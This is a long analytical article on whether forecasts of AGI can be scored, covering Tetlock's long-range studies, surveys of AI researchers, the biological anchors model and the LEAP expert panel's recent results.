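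The long wait to score a forecast is itself a problem. Tetlock asked his questions in 1988 and 1997, could not score the last 25-year forecasts until 2022, and will have to wait until 2097 to score his 100-year forecasts of nuclear war. By the time a forecast of AGI can be scored, the forecaster may have retired and the method may be out of date, so nobody gets the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought good intuition requires. Often nobody even checks the results. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found no sign that the organisers of the best-known long-range studies had ever checked their forecasts.

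### Agreeing that it has happened

A forecasting question should pass what Tetlock and colleagues call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will AGI exist by 2030?" fails because that person would have to ask which definition of AGI to use. Open Philanthropy quotes a similar case from 1964, a forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a program that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would have counted.

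Even questions that look simple can fail the test. Tetlock and colleagues asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. India had exploded a device in 1974 but didn't openly declare itself a nuclear power until its tests of 1998, so people could dispute when it qualified. The researchers rescored the forecasts as if India had declared itself within five years of 1988, and the five-year scores stayed the same to two decimal places. The disputed case made little difference because there were many other countries, but a disputed arrival of AGI would be the only case in the data set.

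One solution is to write down criteria that anyone can check. The forecasting platform Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, and in February 2026 its users gave a 25% chance that a system would meet them by 2029 and 50% by 2033. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers the definition too strict because it includes general robotic abilities, so an AI that could do most remote jobs might still fail. The article also considers it too loose, since an AI could meet all four conditions without being able to carry out long projects or come up with new scientific ideas, and so be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus will be able to score forecasts on this question fairly, but the scores will apply only to the four conditions, which may be met years before or after the arrival of what most people mean by AGI.

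The other solution is to name a judge, as the tournament did with Bostrom. This preserves the broad meaning of the question, but as Open Philanthropy points out, the forecast is then partly about the judge's psychology. A forecaster might give a low probability because they expect Bostrom to be cautious, not because they expect AI to progress slowly. The tournament also asked about Bostrom's verdict by 2100, when he would be 127, so he will probably not be alive to judge the later years of that period.

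### Forecasters who influence one another

Agreement between forecasters is strong evidence only if they reached their views independently. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters worked in teams and wrote down their main arguments. One team cited AI forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Metaculus, and concluded that "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question so thoroughly. Deferring is sensible for someone who wants to be accurate, but it meant that the team's forecast partly copied existing ones.

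When forecasters copy one another, a large group is less informative than it looks. If the errors of 100 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average forecast is only about as reliable as the average of two independent forecasts. Copying also makes individual skill harder to measure, because a forecaster may score well by choosing the right people to copy.

Sarma and colleagues raise the related problem that forecasts can change what happens. They compare AGI forecasts with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers came to use it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast of early AGI could likewise attract investment that brings AGI sooner. It could also alarm a government into stopping large training runs, and so help prevent the predicted event.

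### What studies of long-range forecasts have found

Research on forecasts about other subjects might at least show how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead. Open Philanthropy looked for studies of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many of the forecasts were vague, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare them with. Such a comparison matters because a forecast can be right without skill, as when someone predicts in 1990 that the world's population will be above 5 billion in 2000.

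Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of experts in his earlier work "declined toward chance five years out", which is often repeated as the stronger claim that experts are no better than chance beyond five years. Open Philanthropy found the decline in his data smaller than it had expected. His later Good Judgment Project, the source of much of the evidence about superforecasters, mostly asked about events one to six months away. On one measure, ordinary forecasters in that project did about as well as chance a year before a question closed, while superforecasters did much better than chance and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. This suggests that superforecasters' accuracy declines slowly, but it is weak evidence about forecasts for 2040.

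The study by Tetlock and colleagues covers longer periods. In it, 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Those in 1997 also answered 40 questions about changes to national borders. The table gives average Brier scores. The last column shows the score for always forecasting the frequency with which such changes turned out to happen, which nobody could have known beforehand.

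| Question | Years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always stating the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Changed borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Changed borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Changed borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell with time but didn't disappear. In their 25-year forecasts, the proliferation specialists had given an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Calibration also held up well, with an error of only 0.002 or 0.003 for every group over all periods. The specialists did better mainly because of their resolution, as their knowledge helped them distinguish countries that would acquire nuclear weapons, such as Pakistan, from those that wouldn't, such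 as Brazil.

This is some evidence, but not much, against the view that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead. The specialists made over 800 forecasts about nuclear weapons, but only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed status. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a chance, and they say that the questions were easy and the period was calm.

Expertise improved forecasts of nuclear proliferation but not of border changes. Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that the difference arose because the science relevant to proliferation was better developed, since physics determines what a country needs to build a bomb and no comparable theory explains when borders move. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, also points to the technical nature of proliferation. AGI is a technical subject too,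 but there is no agreed list of what it requires, so in this respect it looks more like the border questions. AGI is also harder to forecast than border changes because it has no earlier cases to learn from, whereas borders had moved many times before 1997.

### Testing the same people on shorter questions

If AGI forecasts can't be scored, perhaps we can judge forecasters by their accuracy on questions that can be. By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the organisers compared each participant's accuracy on them with their estimates of long-term risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate participants leaned towards neither high nor low estimates of risk.

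In this group, the scores couldn't help a reader choose between the optimists and the pessimists. Short-range skill may still be useful over longer periods, since nobody knows yet whose long-range estimates are right. Tetlock and colleagues had a similar problem with forecasts of nuclear war. The proliferation specialists had the better record, but their average forecast for the next 100 years was 40%, close to everyone else's 42%.

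The method would work better if short-range and long-range questions required the same knowledge. The proliferation specialists who forecast well over five years also did well over 25, when only the deadline differed. Whether skill at predicting benchmark scores carries over to AGI in the same way depends on whether AGI will result from the same trends, and the forecasters disagree about that. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and should show whether skill at forecasting two or three years ahead carries over to eight.

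### Forecasting milestones on the way

Intermediate milestones test forecasters on questions closer to AGI. Two forecasters who disagree about AGI can look for an earlier event they also disagree about, such as an AI completing a month-long software project by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 to try this. One side put the risk at 20% and the other at 0.12%. They worked together to find the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

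The strength of the evidence from a milestone depends on how much more likely the milestone is if AGI is near than if it is not. If an event is 90% likely if AGI is near and 60% likely otherwise, its occurrence favours early AGI by 1.5 to 1. Five such events would favour it by 7.6 to 1 if they were independent. But a single cause, such as a sudden rise in spending on AI, could produce all five, and they might then provide little more evidence than one event would.

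A run of successful milestone forecasts also doesn't test the last step, from the milestones to AGI. Someone who thinks AGI needs a separate invention can accept that every milestone was met and still keep the same date for AGI. Milestones are therefore most useful when both sides say beforehand how much each result would change their forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues propose this for their own field, and want reviewers to mark down anyone who later goes back on this commitment without giving a testable reason.

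### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast states a probability on the assumption that something else happens. For example, a forecaster might give AGI by 2032 a 40% chance if training compute keeps growing and a 10% chance if it stops. If the forecaster also thinks growth has a 60% chance of continuing, the overall probability is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%. If governments halt large training runs, readers can ignore the 40% and look at the 10%, so the forecaster can't be blamed for failing to predict the halt or use it as an excuse.

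Splitting a forecast into parts can also reveal disagreements that don't show in the overall probability. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997. One thinks North Korea has a 20% chance of surviving ten years and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving but only a 20% chance of then getting the bomb. Both therefore put the chance that it survives and gets the bomb at 18%. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so the first forecaster had been badly wrong about the regime and the second about the weapons programme, but their overall forecasts would have received the same score.

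Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for another reason, which is that an estimate of how different policies would change AGI's date is more useful to a government than a single date. However, only one of the conditions will come about. If compute keeps growing, nobody can ever score the 10% forecast, and the 40% will still be one forecast about one event.

### Checking whether the numbers fit together

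Today, readers can check a forecast only for coherence. The chance of AGI by 2040 can't be lower than the chance by 2035, and an AI that can do every job can't arrive before one that can do most jobs. If the annual chance of arrival stays constant, a 20% chance within five years implies a chance of 1 − 0.8² = 36% within ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% within 25.

In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, forecasts for 10 and 25 years differed from the compounding formula by an average of 8 percentage points. Most people who gave at least a 10% chance for the first five years raised their later estimates too little. The proliferation specialists seemed to follow the formula most closely. The researchers suggest that coherence and accuracy go together, but the difference in coherence between specialists and others wasn't statistically significant.

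For AGI the compounding rule is only a rough guide, because the chance per year may well rise as AI improves or fall if progress stalls. Changes in the definition of AGI also make forecasts hard to compare. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In a survey soon afterwards, a larger group of them gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. These forecasts would contradict each other if the same group had made both about the same event, because an event can't be less likely to happen by 2070 than by 2050. But the survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, so respondents could defend both numbers.

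Coherence also can't show that a forecast is right. Someone who gives AGI a steady 2% chance of arriving each year should say 18% for the next ten years, and someone who gives it 20% each year should say 89%. Both forecasts are coherent, so checking for coherence can expose careless forecasts but can't help us choose between careful ones.

### Can a single event have a probability?

Some people conclude from all this that a probability for AGI by 2030 is meaningless. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* describes this objection and rejects it. The objection is that probability normally describes outcomes from a well-behaved distribution, such as draws from a bag of coloured balls, and nobody can repeat the year 2030 and count how often it contains AGI.

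Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report one reply, which is that every event is unique in some way. No two houses are identical, yet insurers estimate the chance of a fire by deciding which houses to group together. AGI differs in degree, because people disagree much more about which earlier events to group it with.

A probability for a single event can also describe a degree of confidence, which affects what bets a person should accept. Suppose someone gives 60% to AGI by 2030 and 50% to no AGI by 2030. They should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives by then and $50 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. Buying both tickets would cost $110 and return exactly $100. The guaranteed loss shows that the two probabilities are inconsistent, which they couldn't be if they had no meaning.

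There is also evidence that precise probabilities for unrepeatable events carry information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues rounded numerical forecasts of political events to match common phrases such as "likely". Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss didn't depend on short time horizons or extreme probabilities. This supports putting numbers on single events in general, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 28% chance of AGI from a 35% chance.

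CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers. "Belief" measures how far the evidence supports a claim, and "plausibility" is 1 minus the evidence against it. Suppose we know that one side of a die shows stars and two sides don't, but we know nothing about the other three. The belief that it lands on stars is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6, and the gap shows how much we don't know. For AGI, the two numbers would distinguish a forecaster who has strong evidence for 40% from one who says 40% for lack of any better idea. But someone would still have to judge how strongly the evidence supports the claim, and a wide gap is even harder to score than a single number.

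The more serious criticism is that the numbers, though meaningful, deserve little trust. Narayanan and Kapoor make this criticism of estimates of human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, writing that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask to see the evidence. In a reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus defends numerical forecasts partly because they let others track who keeps getting AI progress right and hold forecasters accountable. That is a good reason to ask forecasters for numbers about next year. But nobody can yet have a track record on the date of AGI, so a reader deciding whether to believe 10% or 50% has to examine the arguments behind those numbers.

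## What past predictions of AGI show

People have been putting dates on human-level AI since 1950, and many of those dates have passed. That year, Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer could pass for a person in 30% of five-minute typed conversations. Later forecasts were bolder. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said he had been misquoted. Simon's deadline passed in 1985 and *Life*'s in 1978.

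Experts have also made mistaken predictions about AI. In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI began as a field, the organizers predicted that a small group of scientists would make a significant advance in one summer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call this wildly inaccurate but think it would have seemed the most reliable estimate at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field's methods, would have seemed much less reliable but was much closer to the truth.

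### Why a list of failures misleads

Until AGI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed is a failure, however skilful the forecaster. Suppose that in 1970 a hundred people had each predicted a different year from 1981 to 2080. By the end of 2026, the first 46 predictions would all have failed. If AGI then arrived in 2045, the predictions of 2040 and 2050 would have been close, but nobody could count them as successes today.

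The predictions that people remember are also unrepresentative, because scientists have more reason to announce, and magazines to print, a prediction of AGI in ten years than one of AGI in a century. People are more likely to make a career of a problem if they think it can be solved soon. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), a review by a small research group, guesses that optimism among people who enter the field makes the median date around two decades too early, and that the preference for publishing short-range predictions adds less than a decade to that error.

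Simon's mistake shows that an eminent insider can be wrong by more than 40 years, but not how often insiders are wrong. It is also weak evidence against a forecast made today for different reasons.

### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to go beyond anecdotes. It uses a database of 257 statements about AI's future, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute collected from literature published since 1950. Ninety-five of the statements gave a date for human-level AI.

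The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% probability, or the median of a group of experts' predictions. When a prediction concerned an AI somewhat below or above human level, he used its date without adjustment. Some cases required judgement. For example, "within thirty years" could be read as a range, which gives a date 15 years ahead, or as a deadline, which gives 30.

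The resulting dates were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about why people choose the dates they do. The data didn't support the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespan the pair could estimate named a date within five years of their expected death. The data gave some support to the theory that forecasters always predict AI in about twenty years, since 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

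Forecasters can keep putting AGI twenty years away without being biased. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year should always give a median of 20 years, so the predicted date gets a year later with each year that passes without AGI. If 3.4% had been correct from 1950 to 2010, there would have been a one in eight chance of no AGI in that period, which counts against the figure but doesn't refute it. Twenty years is, however, a convenient distance for forecasters, because it is close enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that few people will hold them to it. A preference for publishing short-range predictions could also have produced some of the cluster around twenty years.

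Armstrong and Sotala also compared recent predictions with the 15 in the database that had already failed, and found that the predicted dates were similarly far ahead in both groups. They took this as a sign that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. The comparison is limited because no prediction made after 1950 for more than 62 years ahead could have failed by 2012.

### The spreadsheet error

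The paper's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet, and both Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The public data recorded how each person had reached their prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority", but not whether the person was an expert. The "expert authority" label, for people who relied on an expert's intuition, whether their own or somebody else's, appeared on 62 predictions. That was the number the paper attributed to experts, and the other 33 matched the number it attributed to non-experts. The paper therefore appears to have used this label to identify experts, so an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date would have counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney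 Brooks, were in both groups because they had sometimes argued for a date and sometimes just stated one.

Armstrong then produced new figures with the forecasters sorted by occupation.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

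Researchers working on AGI gave much earlier dates than people outside the field. The field may attract optimists, since few people would devote a career to AGI if they expected it in 2150, so the earlier dates don't show that the researchers knew more.

After the correction, the predictions still vary widely, and Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others". But he called the data "incredibly sparse", and they no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference. The 2014 paper repeated that claim before Grace found the error, so the claim appears more than once in the literature.

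### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid part of the selection problem because they also reach people who would never have volunteered a date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 about when machines will be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

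Grace has since run a series of larger surveys with a more demanding milestone. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views would not be much more likely than others to reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives, for each of three surveys, the year by which the combined forecast put the chance of reaching the milestone at 50%.

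| Survey | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey covered four more publication venues than the 2022 survey, but respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change.

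Forecasts for individual tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. This is partly because respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates could not have moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT may also have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their view of any particular task.

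Some revisions moved forecasts later. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for automating all occupations moved back 28 years. In a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Participants from 2016 who were surveyed again had, as a group, moved their date from 2062 to 2076.

### What the survey questions measured

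In all three of Grace's surveys, the forecast date for automating all occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for automating all tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. One possible reason is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may well have led them to give a later date. The surveys also asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks.

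The format of the survey's questions also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive within a given number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers before any processing.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
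|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

The question format changed the forecasts. Respondents who gave probabilities reached a 50% chance of automating every task only at 40 years, compared with 20 years in the other format. The published date of 2047 averages over both formats, so a survey that used only one would have produced a noticeably earlier or later date from the same population.

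Adamczewski argues for combining the tasks and occupations questions into one estimate, and his reaches a 50% probability in 2073. He also found that people had reported the tasks date far more widely than the occupations date, so a reader who has heard only that "AI researchers expect AGI by 2047" has heard the earlier of the survey's two answers. His own figure depends partly on using the median of the respondents' probabilities, whereas Grace's team used the mean, and he is very unsure which is better.

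A single date also hides how much the researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, while another quarter put it above 60%. Grace herself writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", though she thinks they are worth having. The surveys are better evidence of what researchers believe than of when AGI will arrive.

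### Superforecasters and expert panels

Superforecasters have better records than AI researchers on ordinary forecasting questions, so their dates might deserve more trust. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, 80 of them took part alongside 89 experts. Besides asking when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the organisers asked for the date of "advanced AI", a single system that meets four conditions:

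- it reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out
- it answers questions well across many fields
- it solves programming problems at the level of a job interview
- it learns the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

Hadshar reports a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for nine AI experts. The two groups disagreed about AI more than about any other subject in the tournament. They made their final forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The models of 2026 could probably handle the questions and the programming easily, so 2060 now looks late unless the Turing test or the game turns out to be a serious obstacle.

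In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published new dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The milestone this time was AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in mainly non-physical work. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether such forecasts can be scored, adds that the AI must do this for 90% of such work and cost at most five times as much as a person.

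| Forecast | Milestone | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Four tests of one system | 2060 | 2046 |
| Panel, April and May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2047 | 2050 |

Both the milestone and the people forecasting it changed, so this table doesn't show that superforecasters became 13 years more optimistic or experts four years more pessimistic. Outperforming excellent professionals is a much higher bar than passing four tests, so experts whose view of AI progress hadn't changed would have given a later date in 2026.

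The 2026 medians are also conditional on the milestone being reached this century. If a forecaster gives it an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does, the overall chance of arrival by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The forecaster's overall chance reaches 50% only after 2050, so a headline that omits the condition makes the forecast sound earlier than it is.

### Biological anchors

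The surveys and panels collect opinions without showing how people reached them. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead used trends in computing to calculate when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI here means software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, the report put the chance of its arrival at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

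The model compares the training compute that such an AI would need with the amount that a developer could afford. It has four main inputs:

- the compute needed with the methods of 2020
- the rate at which better methods reduce that amount
- the rate at which computing gets cheaper
- the growth in what companies are willing to spend.

Cotra had to estimate the first input indirectly, because nobody had trained such an AI. She used several comparisons with biology, including the computation that a human brain performs and the total performed by all animal brains during evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains the calculation for the brain. A model that did as much computation as a brain might have about 10^15 parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Earlier scaling results suggested that training it would take about H × 10^30 operations, where H is the number of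 seconds the model must wait to find out whether an action worked. The total is about 10^30 if one second is enough, but about 3 × 10^37 if the AI has to learn from projects that last a year, or about 30 million seconds. Cotra did not know which was right, so she took a weighted average of the possibilities.

The date then depends on how quickly developers close the gap. If they need R times as much effective compute as they have, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, they will need

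log(R)/log(g) years.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from 2026, describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. At the growth that Cotra expected, about 3.6-fold a year, crossing it would take 22 years. At the 10.7-fold growth that Epoch AI has since measured, it would take 12. (Growth in the full model isn't constant, so this short version doesn't reproduce her 2052.)

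### Which input went wrong

The review relies on a 2025 evaluation by John Crox, who compared Cotra's inputs with Epoch's data. Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computing. Her large error was to underestimate algorithmic progress, which she expected to make training 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 200%. Over ten years, training becomes about 14 times as efficient at the first rate and about 59,000 times as efficient at the second.

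Her figure came mainly from one study, which had measured how much less compute it took in 2019 to match a 2012 image-recognition program. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, a gain of nearly 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can do yet. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program was an easy task.

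When Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The review treats this as a partial success, since correcting two inputs brings the date close to what many forecasters now believe. But agreement with current opinion can't show that 2030 is right, and since transformative AI has not arrived, no one has shown that 2052 is wrong. The evidence does show that one input was far from the measured value.

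*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the compute needed for AGI is the hard part of the problem and that this is what Cotra got seriously wrong. Under the formula, with growth of 3.6-fold a year, an estimate of the requirement that was 1,000 times too high would make the forecast date about five years too late. The estimate would have to be about 350,000 times too high to matter as much as the error in growth. Biological comparisons could produce an error that large, and nobody will know the true requirement until somebody trains an AGI.

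*Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* questions the assumption that current kinds of model would become transformative with enough compute, which is another form of the scaling-law argument's fourth premise. If the assumption is false, then even with corrected inputs, the biological anchors model gives only the date at which developers can afford a very large training run, which might not produce AGI.

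The model's results also depend heavily on who supplies the inputs. According to Hadshar, replacing Cotra's expectations with some of the superforecasters' from 2022, with the compute requirement unchanged, lowers the chance that developers can afford the necessary compute by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. Given how fast effective compute actually grew, the superforecasters' inputs made the model worse.

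Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now commonly predicted. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn noticed that this overconfidence came partly from the model's use of single values instead of ranges for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. Including even a modest chance of much faster progress would have raised the model's probability of early dates, without anyone having to know the true rate.

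### What a calibrated forecaster's revisions look like

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040, and many other forecasters have since moved theirs to earlier dates. Criticizing them for not moving sooner is fair only if they could have foreseen the revisions.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 and is waiting for a new generation of models. She thinks it equally likely that the models will impress her, which would raise her estimate to 40%, or disappoint her, which would lower it to 20%. Her present estimate is the average of the two:

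0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%

If a forecaster expected her estimate to be 40% next year whatever happened, she would already have her reasons for 40% and should give that figure now. Her estimate may change a lot, but she can't know the direction in advance. If an outsider could reliably predict that her next revision would be upwards, her forecasts would be flawed.

The rule applies to the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed year, averaged over all possible outcomes, including its arrival. It doesn't apply to the median arrival date if we look only at years when AGI fails to arrive. Someone who gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year will move their median one year later for every year it doesn't arrive. So with no other news, forecasts should drift later. The researchers' median of 2060 in the 2022 survey might have become about 2061 in 2023. Instead it became 2047, so something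 other than the passing of time changed their minds.

Forecasters' revisions can all go the same way even if no one could have predicted the direction. A forecaster who is equally likely to revise in either direction has a one in 16 chance of making five revisions in a row that all go the same way. That would be mildly suspicious in one person chosen beforehand. But if 1,000 people all move their dates earlier after the release of ChatGPT, they are reacting to the same surprise, so their number adds very little evidence that they were badly calibrated before it.

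Some revisions look as if the forecaster could have made them earlier. Cotra attributed most of her 2022 change to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people", not to events. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten finds it suspicious that such a change went in the same direction as prevailing opinion. The commenter suggests that social pressure may have set the original date, since a forecast of AGI in the 2030s would have sounded absurd in 2020, and that Cotra would have adjusted other inputs if her estimate of algorithmic progress had given an early date. Alexander replied that looking into this had made him less inclined to believe it, because she had used the only suitable study of algorithmic progress. The commenter answered that Cotra's own update listed about five other changes that shortened her timeline, so she had other ways to reach an earlier date. The dispute can't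 be settled, because nobody can observe what she would have done with a different study.

### What the shift to earlier dates proves

Sarma and colleagues report that predicted dates for AGI have moved earlier in expert surveys, in prediction markets and in models that extrapolate computing trends. On Metaculus, median forecasts went from about 50 years away to about five. Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence, though all the methods have significant limitations. But the methods were not really independent, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers had all seen the same chatbots, and many had read one another's forecasts.

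The shift to earlier dates is good evidence that AI improved faster than most forecasters had expected, and Todd's comparison of recent forecasts with results also supports this. But the shift is much weaker evidence that the new dates are right. Impressive progress would have led people to predict earlier dates whether AGI was five years away or current methods were about to reach a limit that nobody had noticed. Early programs that proved theorems and played draughts encouraged the optimism of the 1950s and 1960s in much the same way.

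Some forecasters have also reversed direction. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and then earlier in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. An estimate of Anthropic's progress prompted the November change, and if METR revises that estimate, their dates should move again, possibly later.

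Forecasters can't reliably predict when AGI will arrive by extrapolating past revisions to forecasts. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. If it had kept moving at 13 years per year, by the middle of 2025 researchers would have expected AI to be able to do every task already.

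## How forecasts that can already be scored have done

Nobody can score the AGI dates yet, but forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue, which anyone can check within a year or two. Many of these predictions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. The panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

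In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel the year before, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. He concluded that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, though only slightly.

### What the LEAP panel expected

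The table compares Todd's forecasts with the median forecasts of the panel's groups. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems.

| Quantity and date | Panel medians | Todd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | – | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
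| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), 2026 | Experts 14% | 23% | At least 33% around the start of 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The 32% forecast for FrontierMath was Todd's alone, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI had already beaten that forecast by the end of 2025, scoring about 40%. According to Murphy and colleagues, only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, so the September 2026 score was already higher than most experts expected for 2030.

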